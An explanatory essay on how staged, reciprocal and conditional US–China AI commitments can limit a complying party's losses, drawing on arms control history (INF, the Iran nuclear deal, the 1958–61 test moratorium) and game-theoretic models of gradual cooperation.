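# How staged, reciprocal and conditional AI commitments limit a faithful party's losses

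## What a capped commitment is and where US–China AI talks stand

A capped commitment is a pledge between rivals, designed to limit how much a party that keeps it can lose if the other side cheats. Arms control treaties have used versions of the idea for decades. The idea is relevant to artificial intelligence because the United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks, but neither trusts the other to hold back.

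Suppose both countries promise that for two years neither will train an AI model larger than the largest it already has. The first country keeps the promise and moves its engineers to other work, while the second keeps training larger models in an undeclared data centre. If the first country finds out only when the two years are over, it has lost two years on that line of work and still has to restart. Now suppose the promise runs for three months at a time, inspectors visit before each renewal, and the first country can resume training within a month. The second country can still cheat, but if the inspectors catch it, it gains only about four months before the first country is training again.

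The faithful party is the country that keeps its pledge. Its exposure is the most it can lose between the start of the other side's cheating and when its own response takes effect. This depends largely on reaction time, the total time needed to detect a breach, decide on a response and carry it out. Reaction time is a little over two years in the first version of the promise and about four months in the second.

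Negotiators can reduce exposure in several ways. They can split a commitment into small steps, so that cheating on any one of them does limited damage. They can arrange matching moves, in which one side takes a modest step and continues only if the other takes a comparable one. A reciprocity trigger ties what one side must do to what the other has done, so that a breach by one releases the other. Negotiators can also delay each step until the previous one has been verified. A sunset clause ends the commitment on a set date unless the parties renew it, and a withdrawal clause lets a party leave lawfully, usually after a notice period. Most of these devices work only if someone notices a breach. A sunset clause is a partial exception because it ends the commitment on schedule either way, but a government that has noticed no breach will probably renew.

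### Frontier models, training runs and computing power

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train it by having computers process enormous amounts of text and other data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its outputs. A training run is this process from start to finish, and for a frontier model it occupies many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

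The usual measure of a training run's size is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. For today's language models, a common approximation is six operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word) of training data. A model with one trillion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Lawmakers already use FLOP thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI starts at 10²⁶.

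Caps usually apply to computing power because it is physical. Few companies can design or manufacture the best chips, and a large cluster of them draws enough electricity to be hard to hide. Data and algorithms, by contrast, fit on a disk, and people carry know-how in their heads. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would draw more than 100 megawatts, but it would complete 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days, so a yearly inspection could miss the whole run.

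A limit on computing power is also an imperfect limit on capability. Better methods get more capability from the same number of operations, so a fixed limit becomes less restrictive over time. Developers can also improve a model after its main training run, or train it on a stronger model's answers, a technique known as distillation. American agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of distillation in September 2026, according to *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

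### Political statements and treaties

A treaty binds states under international law. In the United States, the Senate must consent to it by a two-thirds vote. Its text usually contains definitions, procedures for disputes and terms for leaving. A political statement creates no legal duty. Leaders can agree to one in an afternoon, and a later government can drop it without notice, risking only its reputation. Often there is no shared text, and each government publishes its own account of the meeting, called a readout, which may differ from the other's.

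A treaty can be legally binding without providing any way to verify compliance. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme for years after joining it. For a faithful party, a binding pledge without inspection can be worse than a non-binding political one, because the party is legally bound but learns nothing about what its rival is doing.

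### What the two governments have agreed since 2024

Every US–China understanding on AI so far is political. The first came on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It followed a single round of official AI talks that May. Formal discussion of AI risks then stopped for two years, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, published in May 2026. The nuclear pledge is a principle of about one sentence and does not specify how much a machine may do before a human decides. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, quoted in the article, thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, so he wants the two sides to add operational risk-assessment and control frameworks and agreed red lines.

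Talks resumed after President Donald Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. China's foreign ministry announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI but gave no details of its scope. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said its purpose was to keep powerful models out of the hands of non-state actors. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had spoken of a "race to the top" on safety, which suggests a wider agenda than Bessent's. Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but Beijing did not confirm that timetable.

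The first session of the AI dialogue took about four months to happen. In July, Asia Times (2026) reported that frontier-model risks and intellectual property protection would lead the AI agenda at the leaders' next summit, and that Chinese state media and commentators read the American interest as fear of losing the race. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry confirmed that the first session had taken place during a round of trade consultations in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

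A reported chatbot error may have contributed to the talks. Huxiu, citing CNN, says that in the spring of 2026 an American military analyst used a chatbot that wrongly identified a Chinese cargo ship as carrying nuclear-weapon parts to Iran. US forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation. Neither government has linked the episode to the talks, and Huxiu infers a connection from the order of dates.

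Xi then visited Washington, and on 26 September the two governments announced a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a bilateral channel for communicating about AI incidents. Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) also reported a plan to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' readouts, which match in outline but differ in wording. The White House called the forum a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and placed the next exchange "by November 2026"; the Chinese government called it an AI dialogue and wrote "in November 2026". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text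 does not use it. The difference could simply reflect Trump's preferred wording, but a binding agreement would have to define the systems it covers, and the two governments do not yet use the same name for them.

The incident channel has a larger gap. Bessent said in November that either side should be able to warn the other promptly of a serious incident, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public materials leave out who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify and how either side should respond to an alert. Huxiu adds that the two governments had not settled who decides what counts as a serious threat, and that China wanted to keep Washington from defining it alone. Without an agreed threshold, neither side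 has promised to report any particular incident, so staying silent after one is not a breach.

Bessent also said he expected the November session to cover topics including checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over consequential decisions. The Chinese summary included neither topic. Both would be closer to real restraints than anything agreed so far.

The most recent understanding dates from the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The public knows of it mainly through a television interview that Bessent gave the next day, summarised in Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".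 The second version would leave a lot of smaller-scale automation untouched. No joint text or Chinese confirmation of these terms appears to be public, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. Xi called in Shenzhen for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), but that general position does not confirm a military rule.

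It is unclear whether the November session of the dialogue took place. On 17 November, EconoTimes found that the governments had announced no date for it. A week later, five days after the leaders met, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the session as set for November. No announcement of the session or account of its results seems to have appeared by early December. The Shenzhen understanding came from the leaders' meeting, so it is not evidence that the separate session happened.

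The table sets out which features of a capped commitment each item has on the public record.

| Item | Steps | Conditions | Verification | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use, November 2024 | None | None | None | No terms |
| AI dialogue, May 2026 | None | None | None, though each side can see whether the other attends | No terms |
| Incident channel and next session, September 2026 | One scheduled item, the November session | No public threshold for an alert | None | No terms |
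| Human involvement in military AI, November 2026 | None known | None known | None known | No known terms |

The lack of exit terms matters little, because either government can abandon a political statement at any time. The lack of verification matters more, because if one military quietly handed a decision to software, the other would have no agreed way to find out. Even so, a faithful party probably risks little under these arrangements, mainly because neither government has publicly promised the other to train smaller models, use fewer chips or delay a release. Bessent said that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead. According to Huxiu, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer kept chip export controls off the agenda in September. Those controls limit China's computing power, but the United States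 imposes them unilaterally.

The governments also disagree about where AI rules should come from. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation of AI. A month earlier, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", in Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). His ministry wants the United Nations to be the main channel, a spokesperson said in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). A bilateral arrangement avoids part of this disagreement, and both governments talk about reciprocity. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) refers to a relationship based on "fairness and reciprocity", and the Chinese spokesperson used nearly the same phrase. But both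 were describing relations in general, and neither tied a specific AI duty to the other side's conduct.

Specialists who favour going further mostly propose narrow steps. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, considers a sweeping framework unrealistic and would begin with exchanges on safety evaluation and joint or parallel exercises, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University asks for exchanges on incident reporting and model evaluation, and warns that China would not accept risk-assessment rules that Washington defines alone. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, would next address what developers must do before releasing a system. His proposal would put a duty on companies in both countries,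 and a company that delayed a release to meet it could fall behind one that did not.

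## How much a faithful party can lose, and how a reserve reduces it

A country that holds back while its rival cheats falls behind at the rival's speed minus its own. If a treaty lets each side build two missiles a month and the rival secretly builds 12, the gap widens by 10 missiles a month. It keeps widening for the whole of the faithful party's reaction time, so exposure is a speed multiplied by a time:

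exposure = (rival's speed − own speed) × (detection time + decision time + restart time)

The faithful party can usually close a missile gap later, but only by outbuilding its rival for a while. If the rival uses a temporary advantage to take territory, however, the faithful party may never get it back. Such a permanent loss is in addition to the missile gap, and it makes sense to list it separately because missiles and territory have no common unit.

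Suppose the rival hides 10 extra missiles a month, and the faithful party needs 12 months to detect them, six to decide how to respond and 12 to reopen its own production line. The rival gains 10 × 30 = 300 missiles. If the faithful party has kept the line in working order, with trained staff and parts in stock, it can restart in three months, and the rival gains 10 × 21 = 210. The idle line is a reserve, a capability that a party lawfully keeps while complying so that it can resume quickly.

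Detecting the missiles nine months sooner would have the same effect. But detection depends partly on how well the rival hides them, while the faithful party mostly controls its own reserve.

Whether 300 extra missiles matter depends on how many each side already has. The 1991 START treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers each, so 300 extra missiles would be about 19 per cent of the permitted force and 210 would be about 13 per cent. Neither number would help much in finding the faithful party's submarines at sea, so that party could probably still retaliate. The same number is more serious when forces are smaller. *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented* (Belcher, 1988) reported Senator Jesse Helms's charge that the Soviet Union might have up to 300 medium-range missiles beyond the 650 it had declared. That would have increased the declared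 total by almost half, under a treaty meant to eliminate the whole class.

The formula assumes steady speeds, which suits missile factories better than AI, where progress may accelerate.

### Nitze's standard of effective verification

The treaty Helms opposed was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. Paul Nitze, President Ronald Reagan's senior arms control adviser, defended it before the Senate in 1988 with a definition of effective verification that officials still use. The Arms Control Association's *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* quotes him as saying that verification is effective if the United States can detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and "deny the other side the benefit of the violation". By this standard, the faithful party's response has to take effect before the rival's gain becomes militarily significant.

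The definition leaves open what counts as significant. If analysts set the threshold at 400 missiles, the example above passes even without the reserve. At 250, it passes only with the reserve, and at 200 it fails either way.

American officials had applied a similar test in the 1970s under the name "adequate" verification. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, Reagan's officials wanted something stricter, because they thought the Soviet Union would also commit small violations that did political harm but no military harm. In practice the two standards were much the same. Secretary of State James Baker made the difference explicit during the START hearings, when he added that verification should also reveal patterns of marginal violations. A rival may commit many small violations without any one of them crossing the threshold.

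In a December 1987 speech, reprinted in the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988), Nitze conceded that the Soviets might hide some missiles from inspectors. But he argued that they could not test them, train troops to use them or maintain bases for them without being noticed, so the hidden force would lose its military value. The formula may therefore overstate some losses, because it counts a missile that has been hidden and untested for five years as equal to a new one.

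Large-scale cheating is also harder to hide than a single act. The Arms Control Association lists six things a state must do to conceal an underground nuclear test, such as trapping the radioactive gas and hiding the excavated rock from satellites. Even a state highly confident of managing each one would have only about a 50 per cent chance of hiding one test and about a 15 per cent chance of hiding three.

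Decision time is harder to shorten by technical means. The Congressional Research Service reports that many analysts in the 1970s and 1980s believed Washington would detect Soviet violations but not respond, because it lacked either the weapons or the political will. The Heritage Foundation's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* argued that this had been the pattern since 1961 and that Moscow had kept its gains as a result. Edward Ifft, writing for the Deep Cuts Commission in 2014, called effective response probably the weakest aspect of verification regimes, citing North Korea, Iraq and Iran. If a government never decides to respond, its reaction time has no limit, so better inspections or a larger reserve will not limit its exposure.

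### Breakout time in the Iran nuclear deal

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers applied the same reasoning in reverse. Under Nitze's standard, an analyst starts with the faithful party's reaction time and asks whether the rival's gain in that time would matter. The negotiators started with a gain that would certainly matter, enough uranium for one bomb, and asked how long Iran would need to produce it, which is called its breakout time. If this was longer than the other powers needed to react, they could stop Iran before it had the uranium. Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) reports that American negotiators had instructions to push breakout time to one year and hold it there for a decade or more.

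The basic calculation divides the work needed to enrich uranium for one bomb by the work the centrifuges can do in a year. Natural uranium is 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that weapons need, and bomb material is about 90 per cent. Centrifuges raise the proportion by spinning uranium gas, and engineers measure their output in separative work units (SWU). Olli Heinonen, a former senior official of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), gave the figures in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*. Producing one bomb's worth from natural uranium takes about 5,000 SWU. Iran's first-generation centrifuge, the IR-1, performed 0.75 to 1 SWU a year. At the higher rate, the 9,000 machines then running would have needed 5,000 ÷ 9,000 of a year, or between six and seven months. The deal allowed 5,060 machines to enrich uranium, and the same division gives just under 12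 months.

The real estimate took more into account. Most of the work of enrichment comes at the beginning, so a country with partly enriched uranium has already done much of it. Heinonen calculated that Iran's stock of 3.5 per cent material cut the time for 9,000 machines to three months. The deal therefore limited Iran to 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, enriched to no more than 3.67 per cent. Even 300 kilograms shortens the time somewhat, but machines that run below 1 SWU a year lengthen it. According to *Uranium*, a chapter of a guide to the deal from Harvard's Belfer Center, the official figure of about a year was based on IR-1s performing as they had in the past and staying connected in a way that was inefficient for making bomb material. Some outside experts thought Iran could shorten the time by a few months or more by improving the machines' performance, reconnecting them and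 reinstalling others from storage.

The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020) puts breakout time before the 2013 interim agreement at two to three months. It fell back to between three and six months by June 2020, after the United States had left the deal and Iran had begun to exceed its limits. The one-year figure would have shrunk eventually even if everyone had complied, because the deal let Iran start replacing its IR-1s with better centrifuges after year 10. *Uranium* includes estimates of breakout time at year 15 that range from three months to a few weeks.

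Critics doubted that a year was long enough to detect a breach and respond to it. If Iran did not try to hide a breach, Heinonen thought the IAEA would detect it within about two weeks, and its board would need another week or two to act. If Iran did hide it, laboratory analysis of samples from the site would take at least two months, and a second set would take another month. In an op-ed republished by Derasat as *The Iran Time Bomb*, Heinonen wrote with the former CIA director Michael Hayden and the Iran specialist Ray Takeyh that political steps would add further delay. American agencies would spend months checking the evidence, the IAEA would spend months negotiating access, and the UN Security Council would need a few more months to agree on sanctions. The sanctions would then have to hurt Iran's economy enough to change its policy.

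The International Crisis Group took almost the opposite view. It saw little practical difference between six, 12 and 24 months, because the United States could launch air strikes within days. Both views can be right, because they assume different responses. A year is plenty of time for bombing a known site but probably too short for sanctions. Chin and Lincy (2015), in *What Does a One Year "Breakout" Really Mean?*, concluded that the benchmark depended on a threat of force, whether or not its supporters said so. The deal's staged implementation and its snapback of UN sanctions gave the other powers some protection short of force.

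Breakout time also covered only the sites that Iran had declared. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* notes that American intelligence agencies thought Iran was more likely to use a secret plant. Much of the year could pass before anyone noticed the work there. But the figure also left out the time needed to turn uranium gas into a weapon, which would be at least several more months. The one-year figure was therefore useful for planning, but the world could have had more or less time than that.

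### The 1958–61 test moratorium

An earlier case shows how much a reserve can matter. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a test ban in Geneva. The pause rested on parallel announcements, without a treaty or inspections. At the end of 1959 President Dwight Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, but promised to give notice first. The Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume, and tested a device on 1 September. It carried out some 50 tests in about two months, including one of around 50 megatons.

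The explosions were easy to detect, but Washington had missed the preparation for them. Time's *The Atom* reported that most experts believed the Soviets must have been preparing for at least a year. No one had promised not to prepare, so the Soviet Union had in effect kept a large secret reserve without breaking its word until the day it tested.

The American reserve was much patchier. President John F. Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September, and the first, of a low-yield device, took place in Nevada ten days later. Atmospheric tests, which the weapons laboratories wanted for larger designs and to study the effects of explosions, did not begin until 25 April 1962, almost eight months after the first Soviet test. During the moratorium, the Livermore laboratory had pressed for a programme to cut the notice it needed from about six months to two. In November 1961, only one of the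 three rigs meant to drill into Nevada test sites after an explosion was working, and officials were still comparing Pacific islands for the atmospheric series.

Part of the delay was political. Kennedy did not announce his decision to test in the atmosphere until 2 March 1962. But he had ordered preparations much earlier, so the total delay was shorter than if they had begun after the decision. A government can do the same by preparing its response while still debating whether to use it.

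Keeping people ready was harder than keeping equipment ready. American designers saw little prospect of testing again, so they spent the moratorium on weapons that could enter the stockpile without tests and gave less attention to bold designs that needed experiments. In his March 1962 address, Kennedy said that an open society could not keep its best scientists working on experiments that might never happen, or hold whole laboratories on standby in case another country broke an agreement. His government had considered doing so and decided it would not work.

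It is hard to say how much the United States lost. A panel led by the physicist Hans Bethe found that the Soviet Union was catching up, according to Time's *The Atom Decision to Test*. The earlier Time article said that the American lead had been badly cut, though American weapons were still ahead in quality and number. Kennedy called the country "amply strong for today and tomorrow" and worried more about the years after that. The United States also caught up in testing activity fairly quickly. The four nuclear powers held a record 178 tests in 1962, by the Arms Control Association's count. Eisenhower had also freed the United States to test from the start of 1960, so it lost some of the time by its own choice.

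American officials were determined not to repeat the arrangement. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote to the secretary of state in October 1961 to oppose another uncontrolled moratorium, according to the State Department's document list *October 1961*. In *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*, Kennedy (1963) put off some tests to help the negotiations, but said the United States would stay ready to resume at any time and would not accept another indefinite moratorium.

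### The four safeguards of 1963

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, made their support conditional on four safeguards. Kennedy accepted them, and the Senate approved the treaty in September by 80 votes to 19. The safeguards committed the United States to:

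- an extensive and continuing programme of underground tests
- modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists
- the facilities and resources to resume atmospheric tests promptly if the Soviet Union broke the treaty
- better means of detecting violations and following Soviet and Chinese nuclear activity

These measures fit the formula closely. Underground testing raised the American side's speed, so a Soviet violation would open a smaller gap. Laboratories and standby facilities shortened the time needed to restart, and better monitoring shortened the time needed to detect a violation. None of the measures addressed decision time. Underground testing also partly solved the problem Kennedy had described, because it gave the scientists real work to do.

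A permitted activity that keeps a faithful party safe can also keep the competition going. The National Security Archive notes that the treaty made underground tests routine, which helped both superpowers continue developing weapons.

### Why a reserve can alarm the other side

One side's reserve can look to the other like preparation to break the agreement. After the Soviet series, Kennedy warned of the danger of avoiding atmospheric tests while Moscow could "prepare in secret, and then test at will". Soviet planners may well have thought of their preparations as insurance. Equipment that lets a faithful party resume in three months would let a cheater start just as quickly, so each side's reserve shortens the time it would need to break out. If both sides respond by enlarging their reserves, they may be ready to race as soon as the agreement ends.

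This version of the missile example counts time from when the rival begins preparing to cheat, and keeps 12 months for detection and six for decision. If neither side has a reserve, the rival needs 12 months to prepare and the faithful party responds after 30, so the rival has 18 months to produce missiles and makes 180. If only the rival has a reserve, it prepares in three months and makes 270. If both have one, the rival again prepares in three months, but the faithful party responds after 21, so on these assumptions the rival makes 180, the same as when neither side has a reserve.

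A reserve need not be secret, which answers the objection. Suppose inspectors watch both reserves and would notice within a month if either owner started to use one. A rival that broke out this way would face a response after 10 months: one to detect the breakout, six to decide and three to restart. By then the rival would have had seven months of production, or 70 missiles. Monitoring makes a reserve much less useful for cheating, because a cheater needs to hide what it is doing, but the faithful party loses nothing by it because it has no reason to hide its response.

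The Iran deal followed this approach by letting Iran keep thousands of surplus centrifuges in storage under IAEA monitoring. Alan Kuperman of the University of Texas objected that Iran could use about 14,000 stored machines in a breakout, and wanted them destroyed. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* answered that installing centrifuges is slow. Iran had installed slightly more than 5,000 in the year to November 2012 and another 6,000 the following year. At that pace, 13,000 more would have taken over two years, and inspectors could hardly have missed the work. Destroying the stock might also have made cheating harder to detect, because Iran would have demanded factories to replace machines that broke down, and a legal production line could have hidden an illegal one.

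This reply seems right for centrifuges, which take a long time to install and are under seal until then. It is weaker for a reserve that its owner can switch on in a few days, because even if inspectors see the breach at once, the other government will still need months to decide.

### What an AI reserve could contain

Proposals for AI agreements seem to contain little about reserves, so the nuclear cases are the best guide. A country that had agreed to limit its training runs could keep chips idle, reserve electrical capacity for them, retain its staff and continue whatever research the agreement allowed. It could also keep its training data, code and saved copies of partly trained models, so it would not have to start over.

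*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), which draws lessons for AI from nuclear treaties, describes how Washington and Moscow used satellites, declarations of what they had and where, and inspections to check those declarations. These methods would work for only some parts of an AI reserve.

| Part of the reserve | What it does for the faithful party | What a rival could observe |
|---|---|---|
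| Idle chips | Training can resume within days or weeks if the chips stay installed | Large buildings and cooling equipment, by satellite; the number of chips, through inspections and sales records |
| Spare power | Avoids a wait for new power plants or grid connections | Most of it, since substations, turbines and power lines are hard to hide |
| Staff | Avoids rebuilding experienced teams | Hiring and team sizes in part, but hardly what people know |
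| Permitted research | Keeps the party's own speed above zero and its staff in practice | Published results, and little else without access to the laboratory |
| Data, code and saved models | Saves repeating earlier work | Almost nothing, because the files are easy to copy and store |

Idle chips are the closest equivalent to the stored centrifuges. Inspectors could count them, seal the network equipment that joins them into one large system, and meter the site's electricity. They would easily notice if a sealed cluster began to draw 100 megawatts. But the cluster would also be ready quickly. The 100,000-chip cluster described earlier could finish a very large training run in about a month, so a faithful party that needed six months to decide would respond long after the run ended. Storing the chips away from the buildings would give more warning, but it would also slow the owner's restart.

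Companies that own expensive chips would dislike leaving them switched off, and the chips lose value as better ones appear. A cheaper reserve would be chips that answer customers' questions while the agreement holds and switch to training if it collapses. Companies would prefer this to idle chips, but it is more likely to alarm the other government. From outside, a data centre that serves customers may look much like one that trains a model, so a rival would have little warning of the switch.

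The size of each reserve would be another problem. American export controls limit China's supply of advanced chips, so if each country idled the same share of its chips, the United States would have the larger reserve. Chinese negotiators would probably see the larger reserve as an American breakout capability and ask for each country to idle the same number of chips.

Permitted research would probably keep AI researchers in practice, as underground tests did for weapons researchers. It would also have the same drawback, because researchers who stay in practice find better methods, which make any cap on computing power less restrictive. The rival could not see most of that progress, but it could assume it was happening, since its own researchers would be doing the same work.

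## Splitting a commitment into small steps

In the 1950s the economist Thomas Schelling described a bargain between two people who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does too. Whoever pays first cannot make the other pay, so neither wants to start. If they pay in small instalments, each can stop as soon as the other misses one, and neither risks more than one instalment. Each also has a reason to keep paying, because a missed instalment would end the other person's contributions.

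Small steps therefore do more than reduce a faithful party's exposure. They also make the other side less likely to cheat.

### The condition each step has to meet

At each step, a party compares what it would gain by cheating now with what it would lose later. Let g be the immediate gain from cheating. Let V be the value of continued cooperation from the next step onwards, compared with a collapse of the agreement. Because V lies in the future, the party multiplies it by a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how much it values a benefit one step away relative to the same benefit today. Cheating brings in g and forfeits δV, so the party keeps its promise if

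g < δV

Suppose cheating on a whole pledge would gain a party 100, continued cooperation is worth 40 and the discount factor is 0.9. The discounted value of cooperation, δV, is then 36. If both sides carry out the pledge in one step, it fails, because cheating gains more than cooperation is worth. If they divide it into ten equal steps, cheating on any one step gains only 10, which is less than 36, so neither side has a reason to cheat.

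Three steps of about 33 would also pass, but only narrowly, and negotiators can only guess at V, the value of continued cooperation to a rival. If V were 20 instead of 40, δV would be 18, so three steps would fail but ten would still pass.

The example assumes that each side notices a breach before taking its own next step. If the faithful side needs three more steps to notice, the cheater collects 10 four times, which is worth about 34 today. The cooperation the cheater forfeits is then four steps away and worth only about 26 today, so cheating is the better choice. Small steps taken faster than the other side can react therefore have the same effect as one large step.

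A less obvious assumption is that nobody can quickly undo the earlier steps. A cheater that could take them all back at once would gain 10 at the first step, 20 at the second, 30 at the third and 40 at the fourth, which is more than 36. Destroyed missiles meet the assumption, since a country that has cut up its missiles and closed the factory needs years to replace them. A paused AI training programme may not, because a laboratory with a good reserve can quickly reverse several rounds of restraint and lose only the time.

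### The last step

The example also assumes that continued cooperation is still worth 40 after the final step. Suppose instead that the 40 consists of benefits of 4 from each of the ten steps. After step seven, 12 remains, and its discounted value of 10.8 is just enough to deter a gain of 10. After step eight, only 8 remains, so a party would cheat at step eight. Its rival can predict this, so it expects nothing beyond step seven and cheats at step seven. The same reasoning applies to each earlier step, so even the first step fails.

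Smaller steps do not solve this problem, because a party can always gain by breaking the commitment at the last step, when it has no later steps to lose. Something valuable has to continue after that step, such as inspections of the other side, trade or the prospect of a further agreement.

People may not reason this strictly. In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016) ran a laboratory game in which two players decide twice whether to cooperate, with a temptation to cheat each time, and can choose how to divide the stakes between the rounds. They assumed that some people cooperate as long as they think the other player is likely enough to do so. With enough such people, players may still cooperate in the last round. It is hard to say how many governments behave this way, and a treaty's designers would be unwise to count on it.

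### Steps that nobody can undo

Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, studied cooperation that cannot be undone, with disarmament as one example. In their model, two identical players each choose a level of cooperation in every period, and they can raise it later but never lower it. A player gains when the other's level rises and loses when its own does, and both see every move. If one of them fails to raise its level on schedule, the other can punish it only by no longer raising its own. The players therefore cannot jump straight to full cooperation, because neither would then have any increases left to withhold.

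Their main result is that, on the best path where both players move together, either there is no cooperation or the level of cooperation rises every period without ever reaching its limit. If payoffs vary smoothly with the two players' levels, that limit is below full cooperation, however patient the players are. At the limit, a player's loss from raising its own level slightly, divided by its gain from an equal rise in the other's, equals the discount factor.

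In one example, a player's payoff is the other's level of cooperation minus half the square of its own, and full cooperation is a level of 1. With a discount factor of 0.8, the players start at 0.4, move to 0.5 and then to about 0.56, and gradually approach 0.8. They don't reach 1 because the joint gain from another increase almost vanishes near full cooperation, while the saving from skipping one's own increase does not. More patient players get closer to full cooperation.

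The result is different if each unit of cooperation has the same cost and the same benefit up to full cooperation. The players then approach full cooperation if the discount factor is greater than the ratio of cost to benefit, and otherwise do not cooperate at all. If the ratio is 0.45 and the discount factor is 0.9, each step covers half the remaining distance to full cooperation, so the players reach 50 per cent, then 75, then 87.5.

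Some goals bring most of their benefit only when they are completed. Lockwood and Thomas show that players never finish working toward such a goal, no matter how patient they are, so they never get most of the benefit. A total ban on a dangerous technology might be like this, if one small secret project is nearly as dangerous as several.

They also found that a little reversibility helps. If players can take back a small share of their cooperation, cheating gains a player more but punishment also hurts more, and in their model the harsher punishment matters more. The earlier example, where the ability to undo earlier steps made the fourth one fail, differs because only the cheater could go back. In the model, both players can, and each sees the other do it. A reserve gives a faithful party a similar way to punish. Reversibility is dangerous when one side can go back much faster than the other,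 or without the other noticing.

### Steps that reveal intentions

The players in that model know each other's intentions, but the United States and China do not. When intentions are uncertain, a small step also tests them. A party with no use for lasting cooperation may cheat early, while little is at stake, according to a research summary on Grantome, a database of grants. Its examples are treaties on arms reductions and troop withdrawals, and it adds that governments rarely conclude a huge agreement quickly.

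The economist Joel Watson modeled two long-term partners who set the stakes together and then decide separately whether to cooperate or betray. In the best outcomes identified in *Starting Small and Commitment*, the partners generally begin with low stakes and raise them. Untrustworthy partners reveal themselves quickly, and two trustworthy ones can cooperate however pessimistic they were at the start. In *Starting small and renegotiation*, Watson (1999) studied partners who can renegotiate as they go. They also start small, but untrustworthy partners don't reveal themselves as quickly. This version is probably closer to diplomacy, because two governments can change their timetable whenever both want to.

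A step can also be so small that it reveals nothing. The political scientist Andrew Kydd examined this in a two-round model, which Yoder and Haynes (2020) restate with simple payoffs in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*. A benign state gets 2 if both sides cooperate and 1 if it exploits a cooperative rival. For a hostile state, these two payoffs are reversed. Either kind loses 1 if its rival exploits it and gets 0 if neither side cooperates. In the first round, all these payoffs are multiplied by α, which measures the size of the first step. Trust, t, is the probability that the other state is benign.

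A first step is most useful if benign states take it and hostile ones refuse, because two benign states can then cooperate safely in the second round. The payoffs determine how large it has to be:

- A hostile state that cheats at once expects 2αt. If it pretends to be benign, it expects α(2t − 1) in the first round and 2t from cheating in the second. It cheats at once if α is more than 2t.
- A benign state expects α(3t − 1) + 2t if it cooperates and αt if it holds back. When t is below one half, it cooperates if α is less than 2t/(1 − 2t).

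At 20 per cent trust, the first round must therefore be worth between 40 and 67 per cent of the second. At 10 per cent trust, the range is 20 to 25 per cent. A suitable first step exists at any level of trust, as Kydd argued, but when trust is low the step must be small and the negotiators have little room for error.

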